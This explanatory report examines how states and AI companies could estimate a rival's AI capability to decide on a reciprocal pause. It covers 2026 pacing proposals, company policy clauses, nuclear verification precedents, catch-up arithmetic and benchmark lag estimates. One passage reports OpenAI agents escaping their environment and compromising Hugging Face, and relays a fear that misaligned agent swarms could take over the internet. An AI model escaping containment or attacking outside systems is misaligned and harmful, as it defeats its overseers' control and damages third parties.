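# Estimating a rival's AI capability to decide on a reciprocal pause

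## Reciprocal pauses and the estimates they depend on

A reciprocal pause is a halt or slowdown in frontier AI development that each party keeps only while the others do. The parties may be states, chiefly the United States and China, or companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As of December 2026 the idea exists mainly as a set of proposals, plus a few conditional clauses in company policies. Under all of them, a party has to find out what its rivals are doing, which the rivals have commercial and military reasons to keep secret. It must therefore rely on an intelligence estimate, a judgment from incomplete evidence of what a rival can do, what it is training and whether it has stopped. Governments have got such estimates badly wrong before, as when American officials in the late 1950s came to believe in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

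The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A developer makes a model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. It may then release the model to the public or keep it back, perhaps for internal use. A rival can test a released model by signing up for it, but has no such access to an unreleased one. The lag is the number of months between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching it. The same interval is also called the first developer's lead.

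A trigger is the event or level of capability that starts or ends a party's obligation to pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for AI companies, the trigger is a test that finds dangerous capabilities in a model. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A trigger can also be something a rival does, such as starting a large training run, in which case someone has to detect it.

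### Why restraint comes with conditions

When a developer is worried about its own technology, the usual argument against stopping is that stopping alone achieves little. Anthropic makes this argument in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others go on training and deploying with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research.

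*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, two developers can each pause or race. Suppose each gets 3 if it races while the other pauses, 2 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 2p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Racing is worth one point more whatever p is, so in this version the developer races regardless of its estimate of the rival.

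A promise to pause only while the other side does changes the incentives, because neither side can race alone for long. Once the rival notices, it resumes too, and each side gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it could have had if both had kept pausing. This works only if the rival notices soon.

Developers may not rank the outcomes in the textbook order, though. A developer who thinks uncontrolled AI could be a catastrophe for everyone, including its builder, may well prefer a joint pause to winning. Swapping the top two values makes pausing together worth 3 and racing alone worth 2. Pausing is then worth 3p and racing p + 1, so pausing is the better choice whenever p is above one half. (Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.) The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on them. Still, for a party that prefers a joint pause, the decision depends on p, which an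 intelligence estimate supplies.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for pacing frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse the statement.

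Support was uneven across companies. An early tally that Mowshowitz quotes had 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, and he remarked on the absence of SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI. Such an absence matters for a reciprocal arrangement because one unbound competitor can be enough to make the others nervous.

The statement came out just after a concrete example of the worry, in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It did not make the pause conditional on anyone else's behaviour. The pause also illustrates the estimating problem on a small scale, because when Mowshowitz mentioned it, his evidence was a podcast remark by OpenAI's chief executive,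 Sam Altman.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

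1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

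Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. But a slowdown that each side keeps only while the other does is still a reciprocal pause in the sense used above. The caveat in his third step concerns the subject of this report, estimating a rival's AI capability.

Amodei's plan needs an estimate of the US lead even if China never agrees to anything. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Alex Shultz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that US companies hold over Chinese ones, because he thinks Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If American companies believe they are twelve months ahead and slow down by nine, but the true lead is six months, they end up three months behind. If the true lead is eighteen months, they could have spent nine more months on safety work without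 falling behind. The lead can also change quickly. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic judged that a single release by the Chinese developer DeepSeek had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6.

Critics objected to the China passage on several grounds. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. This is effectively a charge of threat inflation, which means overstating a rival's capability or intentions relative to the evidence. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in. One country might have the better model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, and a lead in one area is little evidence of a lead in the other. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should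 Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. His point also applies to estimates, because the people best placed to judge how far ahead they are also have the largest financial stake in the answer.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build AI safely. In the third step, he now named China explicitly and paired coordination on safety with continued export controls. Most of the essay concerns American law, for which he proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems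 improving their successors, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic also delayed its next big training run by six weeks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer on China as being that America has other ways to restrain its rival and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The second point again relies on a claim about how far China lags behind.

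Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, that the US lead over China is far shorter than that, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. He and Amodei disagree mostly about the first claim. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland and his colleagues do not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A decent lead might be long enough if Amodei is right about the time needed, and China's consent would then be helpful but not essential. If Lifland is right, no plausible lead is long enough, and measuring the lag more accurately will not make a slowdown by one country sufficient.

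Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. It should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may". Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing. This plan depends on intelligence about China at least as heavily as Amodei's does. The United States would have to judge what Chinese leaders are determined to do, which is harder than judging what their models can do. If it resumed, it would also have to keep measuring the lag between the two countries.

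China has to make the same estimates about the United States. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so a pause that freezes the present lag may be unattractive to Beijing even if it could be verified perfectly. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were nearing human-level general AI might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became durable. They could act on that belief even if it were wrong. There has been some movement towards sharing information. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes an incident-reporting hotline between the two governments, and IFP, a think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

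### Company policies that already turn on rivals

AI companies have estimated each other's capabilities for years. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year. More recently, companies have begun to make commitments that depend on such estimates.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The commitment applied whatever anyone else did, so it did not depend on estimates of rivals' capabilities. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors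 are blazing ahead".

The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has an appendix of commitments about competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Separately, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors at or near that level can make such an argument themselves, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if it has to. The appendix requires no delay when a competitor is close behind and poorly protected, which is the situation most people mean by a race. Anthropic (2026) does say it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

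The definition of "highly capable" makes the estimate harder. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". To invoke the clause about being in the lead, the company needs clear evidence that no rival will soon reach a threshold that it has had trouble defining even for its own models, which it can examine freely. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies.

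OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction and concerns safeguards, not pauses. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer, sharing information to support that claim. When it announced a later governance document for regulators, OpenAI said that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. Because the clause covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, the required confirmation may be difficult. An outsider can test how easily a released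 model gives dangerous help, but it is harder to confirm anything rigorously about a system that has never left a rival's own computers.

### Two ways to be wrong

Once a pause is in force, a party can believe that a rival is racing when it has stopped (a false alarm), or that the rival has stopped when it is racing (a missed violation). Similar errors can occur before a pause begins. A government that overrates its rival may never offer a pause, and one that underrates its rival may slow down by more than its lead allows.

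With the same evidence, a party can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. A party that resumes at the first suspicious data centre will miss few violations, but it will also end pauses that everyone was keeping. The two companies' clauses favour opposite errors. Anthropic has a duty to delay only when there is clear evidence that no rival is close, so when in doubt it may continue, and its more likely mistake is to continue because of a competitor that was never close. OpenAI must confirm a rival's lapse before relaxing its safeguards, so when in doubt it keeps them, and its more likely mistake is to keep them after the rival has quietly dropped its own. Lifland's rule for resuming is closer to OpenAI's.

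A false alarm may also be harder to discover than a missed violation. A party that misses a violation may learn of it from the rival's next release, though by then the lead has gone. After a false alarm, the mistaken party resumes training, and its rival sees a real violation and resumes too. From then on, the evidence shows a rival that is racing, which matches the original estimate, so the mistake may never be discovered.

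## What the estimate must show, and how soon

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes an Anthropic statement that a pause would require each developer to verify that the others "have actually stopped". What counts as stopping is not obvious. A rival might finish a powerful model the week before a pause begins and release it a month later. Another might be training nothing today while it fills a new data centre with chips to use in the spring. Two analysts could agree on every fact in either case and still disagree about whether the rival has paused. So before anyone collects evidence, the question of whether a rival has stopped has to be replaced with claims that evidence could count against.

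### Capability, activity and intention

A claim about capability concerns what the rival's best model can do, for instance whether it can complete half of a fixed set of research tasks unaided. A claim about activity concerns what the rival is doing, and under most proposed pauses the activity that matters is a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines such a run by a threshold for total computation. A usable claim might be that no organisation in the country has used more than 10^27 operations (an illustrative figure) to train a single model since 1 January. A claim about intention concerns whether the rival's leaders mean to keep the pause or break it.

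"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. No count of Chinese chips could refute this, because it is a prediction about what Beijing would choose to do under an agreement that does not exist yet.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A rival can gain capability without a large training run by stealing the leader's model or by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A large run can fail to add capability. And a government may sincerely intend to keep a pause that one of its companies is breaking.

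| Claim | What an observer would see if it is true | What an observer would see if it is false | Sources that could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** the rival has a model at or above a stated level | Its models pass new tests at that level; its products do things that weaker models cannot | Its models fail those tests even when testers try hard to draw out their best work; its own staff rely on foreign models for difficult tasks | Outside tests of released models; agreed access to unreleased ones; insiders |
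| **Activity:** the rival is carrying out a large training run | Thousands of chips work together for weeks; chips and engineers move to undeclared sites; capability later jumps without a declared cause | Records account for the chips' working hours; inspectors find them serving customers or idle; capability stays flat | Chip inventories, inspections, satellites, workload records, interviews, whistleblowers |
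| **Intention:** the rival means to keep the pause | Leaders order compliance and punish breaches; they admit inspectors and protect whistleblowers | Leaders fund secret sites, obstruct inspectors or order staff to prepare an early restart | Intercepted communications, people close to the leaders, budgets, conduct under earlier agreements |

Some of these signs are weak on their own. A data centre at full power could be training a model or answering customers' questions, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell which from power readings if a capable state wanted to hide it. A government might stockpile chips because it plans to cheat, or because it fears that the other side will.

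A pause is much harder to check if it covers research as well as training runs, as it does in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. (An H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing chips, equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea still works at scale, so an observer has a better chance of detecting those tests. For covert projects, Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of a list of possible measures, followed by intelligence gathering. The list also includes testing models for unexplained capability gains. This uses a claim about capability as evidence of activity, and the evidence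 comes only after the work has succeeded.

In arms control, intelligence agencies have been able to answer some questions with much more certainty than others. START, signed in 1991, limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) found that US intelligence could count deployed missiles in silos with virtual certainty. For missiles in storage, the Director of Central Intelligence could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures. He could give only an upper limit, saying that the Soviets had not run a large programme to store several hundred or more undeclared missiles.

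American officials nevertheless called the treaty effectively verifiable. According to the committee, a major reason was that they thought Russia was neither able nor motivated to cheat. A judgment partly about intention therefore made up for missiles that nobody could count. The committee wrote that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. It also feared that the Russian military might be continuing a biological weapons programme against civilian leaders' wishes, in which case reading those leaders' intentions correctly would not have helped.

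A rival's intentions can change in a crisis or under a new leader, while its chips stay where they are. This is a good reason to report the judgment about intention separately, so that readers can see how much of the overall conclusion depends on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, makes no judgment about intention at all when it analyses the technical routes by which a state could acquire material for a bomb.

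### Timely detection

A correct finding is of little use if it comes after the violator has gained what it wanted. Nuclear safeguards agreements therefore aim at what the IAEA calls the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, where diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. Planning inspections to meet that aim required numbers, so in 1977 an advisory group proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

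A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which nobody can rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. In the IAEA's safeguards glossary it is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb:

- 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal
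- 1 to 3 weeks from pure compounds such as oxides
- 1 to 3 months from plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel
- 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium

The shorter the conversion time, the more often inspectors have to look. If they checked irradiated fuel only once a year, a state that diverted some the day after an inspection could have its bomb parts ready at least nine months before the next one. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process and has built the rest of the weapon.

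For an AI pause, the equivalent of a significant quantity is the smallest violation that would matter, such as a training run above the threshold. The equivalent of conversion time is catch-up time, the number of months a rival training in secret would need to reach the paused leader's level. It is best to decide what size of violation would matter before looking for violations. During the START review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to say how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant. The committee would have preferred a definite answer, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios.

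An AI threshold is harder to maintain than a nuclear one because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so the threshold would need regular revision. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each might share a large run, which inspectors could miss if they applied the limit to each building separately.

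### How much time is left

Suppose the leader pauses with a lag of 7 months over a rival that secretly keeps training at its old pace. The leader takes 3 months to detect the violation, 1 month to decide what to do and 2 months to get its own training going again. The margin is the time left over:

margin = catch-up time − (detection + decision + restart)

At the old pace, the catch-up time equals the lag, so the margin is 7 − (3 + 1 + 2) = 1 month. The leader resumes work one month before the rival would catch up, but its lead has shrunk from 7 months to 1. Comparisons of released models suggest that the US leads China by very roughly 4 to 9 months. Subtracting the same 6 months would give a margin between −2 and 3 months, so the leader could restart either before or after the rival catches up.

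| Lag (months) | Response time (months) | Margin (months) | Chance of detection in time, if detection takes 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 28% |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 74% |
| 9 | 6 | +3 | 86% |

The last column lets detection time vary instead of fixing it at 3 months. It follows *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, in which findings arrive at random at a steady rate. If the average wait is 3 months, the chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−w/3). If the lag is 7 months and the leader needs 3 to decide and restart, 4 months remain for detection, and about one violation in four would be detected too late despite the positive margin. A lower chance of timely detection may still deter a rival. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating, although this result depends on payoffs chosen for illustration,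 and 68% of attempts would still succeed.

Three months may be optimistic even as an average. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's help.

The single month for deciding looks optimistic too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Washington began to suspect a Russian violation in 2013 but did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014, according to RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*. Russia repeatedly denied the violation, and the United States waited until October 2016 to call a meeting of the treaty's verification commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Meanwhile,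 Russia deployed several battalions with the disputed missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, more than 18 years after regular inspections had ended, as The Foreign Service Journal (2020) recounts. RUSI's article argues that a prompt inspection would have left Moscow little room for denial. If so, better evidence shortens the time needed to decide as well as the time needed to detect a violation. A paused developer could also save time by settling in advance which findings would make it restart, taking into account the harm of restarting by mistake.

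The example also assumes that the leader has measured the lag correctly, that its training returns to full speed after 2 months, and that the harm occurs when the rival catches up. The last assumption is debatable. In one of Gan's scenarios, the rival cheats throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. A negative margin is therefore disastrous only if a temporary lead is very valuable.

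The most important assumption is that the rival catches up no faster than before. A rival that speeds up by a sixth covers a 7-month lag in 6 months, which eliminates the margin. The leader cannot shorten this delay by organising itself better, and it cannot tell from the lag alone how fast the rival would close it.

The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and a halted United States would provide nothing new to copy.

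Gan turns this argument into a formula. Each month the follower advances by a fixed amount a through its own research, and it also closes a share δ of the remaining gap by borrowing from the leader. If the gap is G when the leader halts, catching up takes

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The ratio δG/a compares the follower's borrowed progress with the progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time equals the lag when the ratio is close to zero, as in the example above, and is about twice the lag when the ratio is about four.

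Gan's fuller model also includes growth in computing power, which doubles every six months, even during the pause. A rival that starts 6 months behind and cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74, because it has more chips by then. Subtracting the 6-month response time leaves margins of 6, 2.6 and about minus 0.3 months, although the measured lag is the same in all three cases. A rival with as much computing power as the leader, and no need to borrow, catches up in 4.4 months if it cheats from the first day, which leaves a margin of minus 1.6 months.

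Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model to match, so both figures rest on the same group's judgment and don't independently confirm that a halted leader would have a year. The year also depends on the rival not stealing the leader's best model. Theft would close the gap almost at once, and the AI Futures Project says American companies' security is far from able to stop a determined state.

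When developers are at the same level, as some of the leading American companies roughly are, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. A follower that pauses while the leader cheats falls further behind. If China paused for 6 months while an American developer 7 months ahead kept training at its old pace, the lag would grow to 13 months. Beijing would have to ask how large a lead it could tolerate, rather than how soon a cheater could catch up.

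A fixed end date can limit the damage in the first case, where the leader pauses and the rival cheats. If the pause ends before the rival could catch up, the leader stays ahead even if it never detects the cheating. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would be short enough against a rival that was four months behind and kept to its old pace.

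## Measuring a rival's released models

The lags of 4 to 9 months in the worked example come from testing released models, which is the easiest part of the estimate. Anyone can buy access to a rival's product, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. But testers have to convert scores into months of lag, and their estimates vary widely. For Chinese models released between April and July 2026, published estimates ranged from just over 1 month behind the United States to about 8.

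### From scores to months

The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model and the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that nothing was misconfigured. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five domains. The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February.

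| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
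| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are held out, meaning that their tasks are not public and developers should not have been able to train on them. (A few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.)

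A simple average of these percentages would be hard to interpret, because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer exam questions of unequal difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

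A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves the task half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

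It then expressed ability in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5 had 3^2.3, or about 12 times, the odds of solving any given task. (In later publications CAISI describes the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which would make it 14 times. The "three" is probably a rounded 3.16.)

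Twelve times the odds can be a large or a small difference in score, depending on how often V4 Pro succeeds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 92% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 96% of the time, the gap must be less than 4 percentage points.

The factor of 12 comes from the fitted model and doesn't appear in the raw scores. The largest odds ratio in the table is about 5, on the hacking challenges, excluding the benchmark on which GPT-5.5 got everything right. The difference may be mostly because each percentage averages over easy and hard tasks, which shrinks the ratio, but it is still a reason not to take "12 times" too literally.

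To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date, as described in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A model counts as a frontier model if it beats every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have reached now. For V4 Pro it was about 8 months, and the closest American match was GPT-5, from August 2025.

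Progress has been less even than a straight line suggests. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points in August, the American frontier rose 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 and another 260 in less than three months after that, an average of a little over 50 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of error was 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress at that pace. So errors in scoring the model cannot explain why published lags differ by several months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

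### Other tests, other lags

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about 2 months old. CAISI's table shows how the choice of benchmarks could produce this result. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but fell far behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, none of which DeepSeek reported. The weighting also matters, because ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test given to V4 Pro and so counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

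A Chinese official would have some reason to distrust the longer figure. CAISI is an American agency, it wrote PortBench itself, and outsiders cannot see or rerun it. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. That addresses the suspicion that it ran many tests and kept those on which Chinese models did badly, but a suite fixed in advance could still happen to favor American models.

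In CAISI's favour, an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, created the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. V4 Pro's widest deficit, 39 percentage points, was also on the hacking challenges, which are public. Keeping some tests private is useful because developers can train on anything published. If two governments wanted to base a trigger on such scores, they would probably need private tests that both had helped to write.

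Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found shorter lags, using only cyber tests and comparing open-weight models with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best models from four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older.

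V4 Pro had a similar problem with long tasks. It was about 5 months behind on the narrow tasks, but in the simulated network attack it did worse than a 7-month-old model that was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. For judging a rival's ability to automate AI research, trouble with long tasks might matter more than a lack of hacking skill.

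CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found that its overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about 6 months. The lag was shorter in cyber, where it resembled Opus 4.6, from 4 months earlier. The overall lag is 2 months shorter than V4 Pro's, but the two aren't directly comparable because CAISI changed the test suite in between. The results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test, and abstract reasoning was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

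Public leaderboards show the smallest gaps. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford University's AI Index had the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

These percentages and CAISI's 8 months don't necessarily conflict. When both models score above 90%, a gap of 3 percentage points may represent a large difference in ability, as in the example above, or it may be noise. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 3 points on SMT 2025, a test with 58 questions, so the difference is fewer than two questions. A percentage gap also doesn't convert to time at a fixed rate, so a 3-point gap is of very little use for estimating how long a pause could last.

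Epoch AI, a research group, tries to avoid the problem of crowded scores with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The index also uses item response theory, but it estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones in addition to how hard the benchmark is. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. In a comparison of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

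Epoch AI's newer comparison of open-weight and closed models covers January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average lag was 4 months. This test is lenient, because the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is 6 months. The average difference in ability was 8 points, which is about 7 months of progress at 14 points a year. The same scores can therefore support an estimate of 4, 6 or 7 months, depending on the method.

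Other estimates for open-weight models fall in the same range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives 4 to 8 months, based on outside data. Mozilla's figure is 4 months, as reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model. It then grows by a month every month until the next release, as long as the leader kept improving during the period the follower has yet to match. A model that is 5 months behind in July will be 10 months behind in December if the follower releases nothing better. Epoch AI's daily average and CAISI's trend lines smooth this out, but a headline on release day will show the lag at its minimum.

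### Kimi K3 and the lead that disappeared for a week

DeepSeek caused alarm when it released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's index had R1 briefly matching the best American system that February. Anthropic judged that the release temporarily cut the American lead by a year. Epoch AI's scores put R1 above OpenAI's four-month-old o1-mini and below the month-old full o1, which suggests that R1 was close to the frontier but not at it. American developers released several stronger models within months.

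On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model yet. The next day Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, a public ranking. In Arena's broader text ranking it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less. Axios cited CAISI's spring estimate of an 8-month American lead and suggested that this lead might have collapsed.

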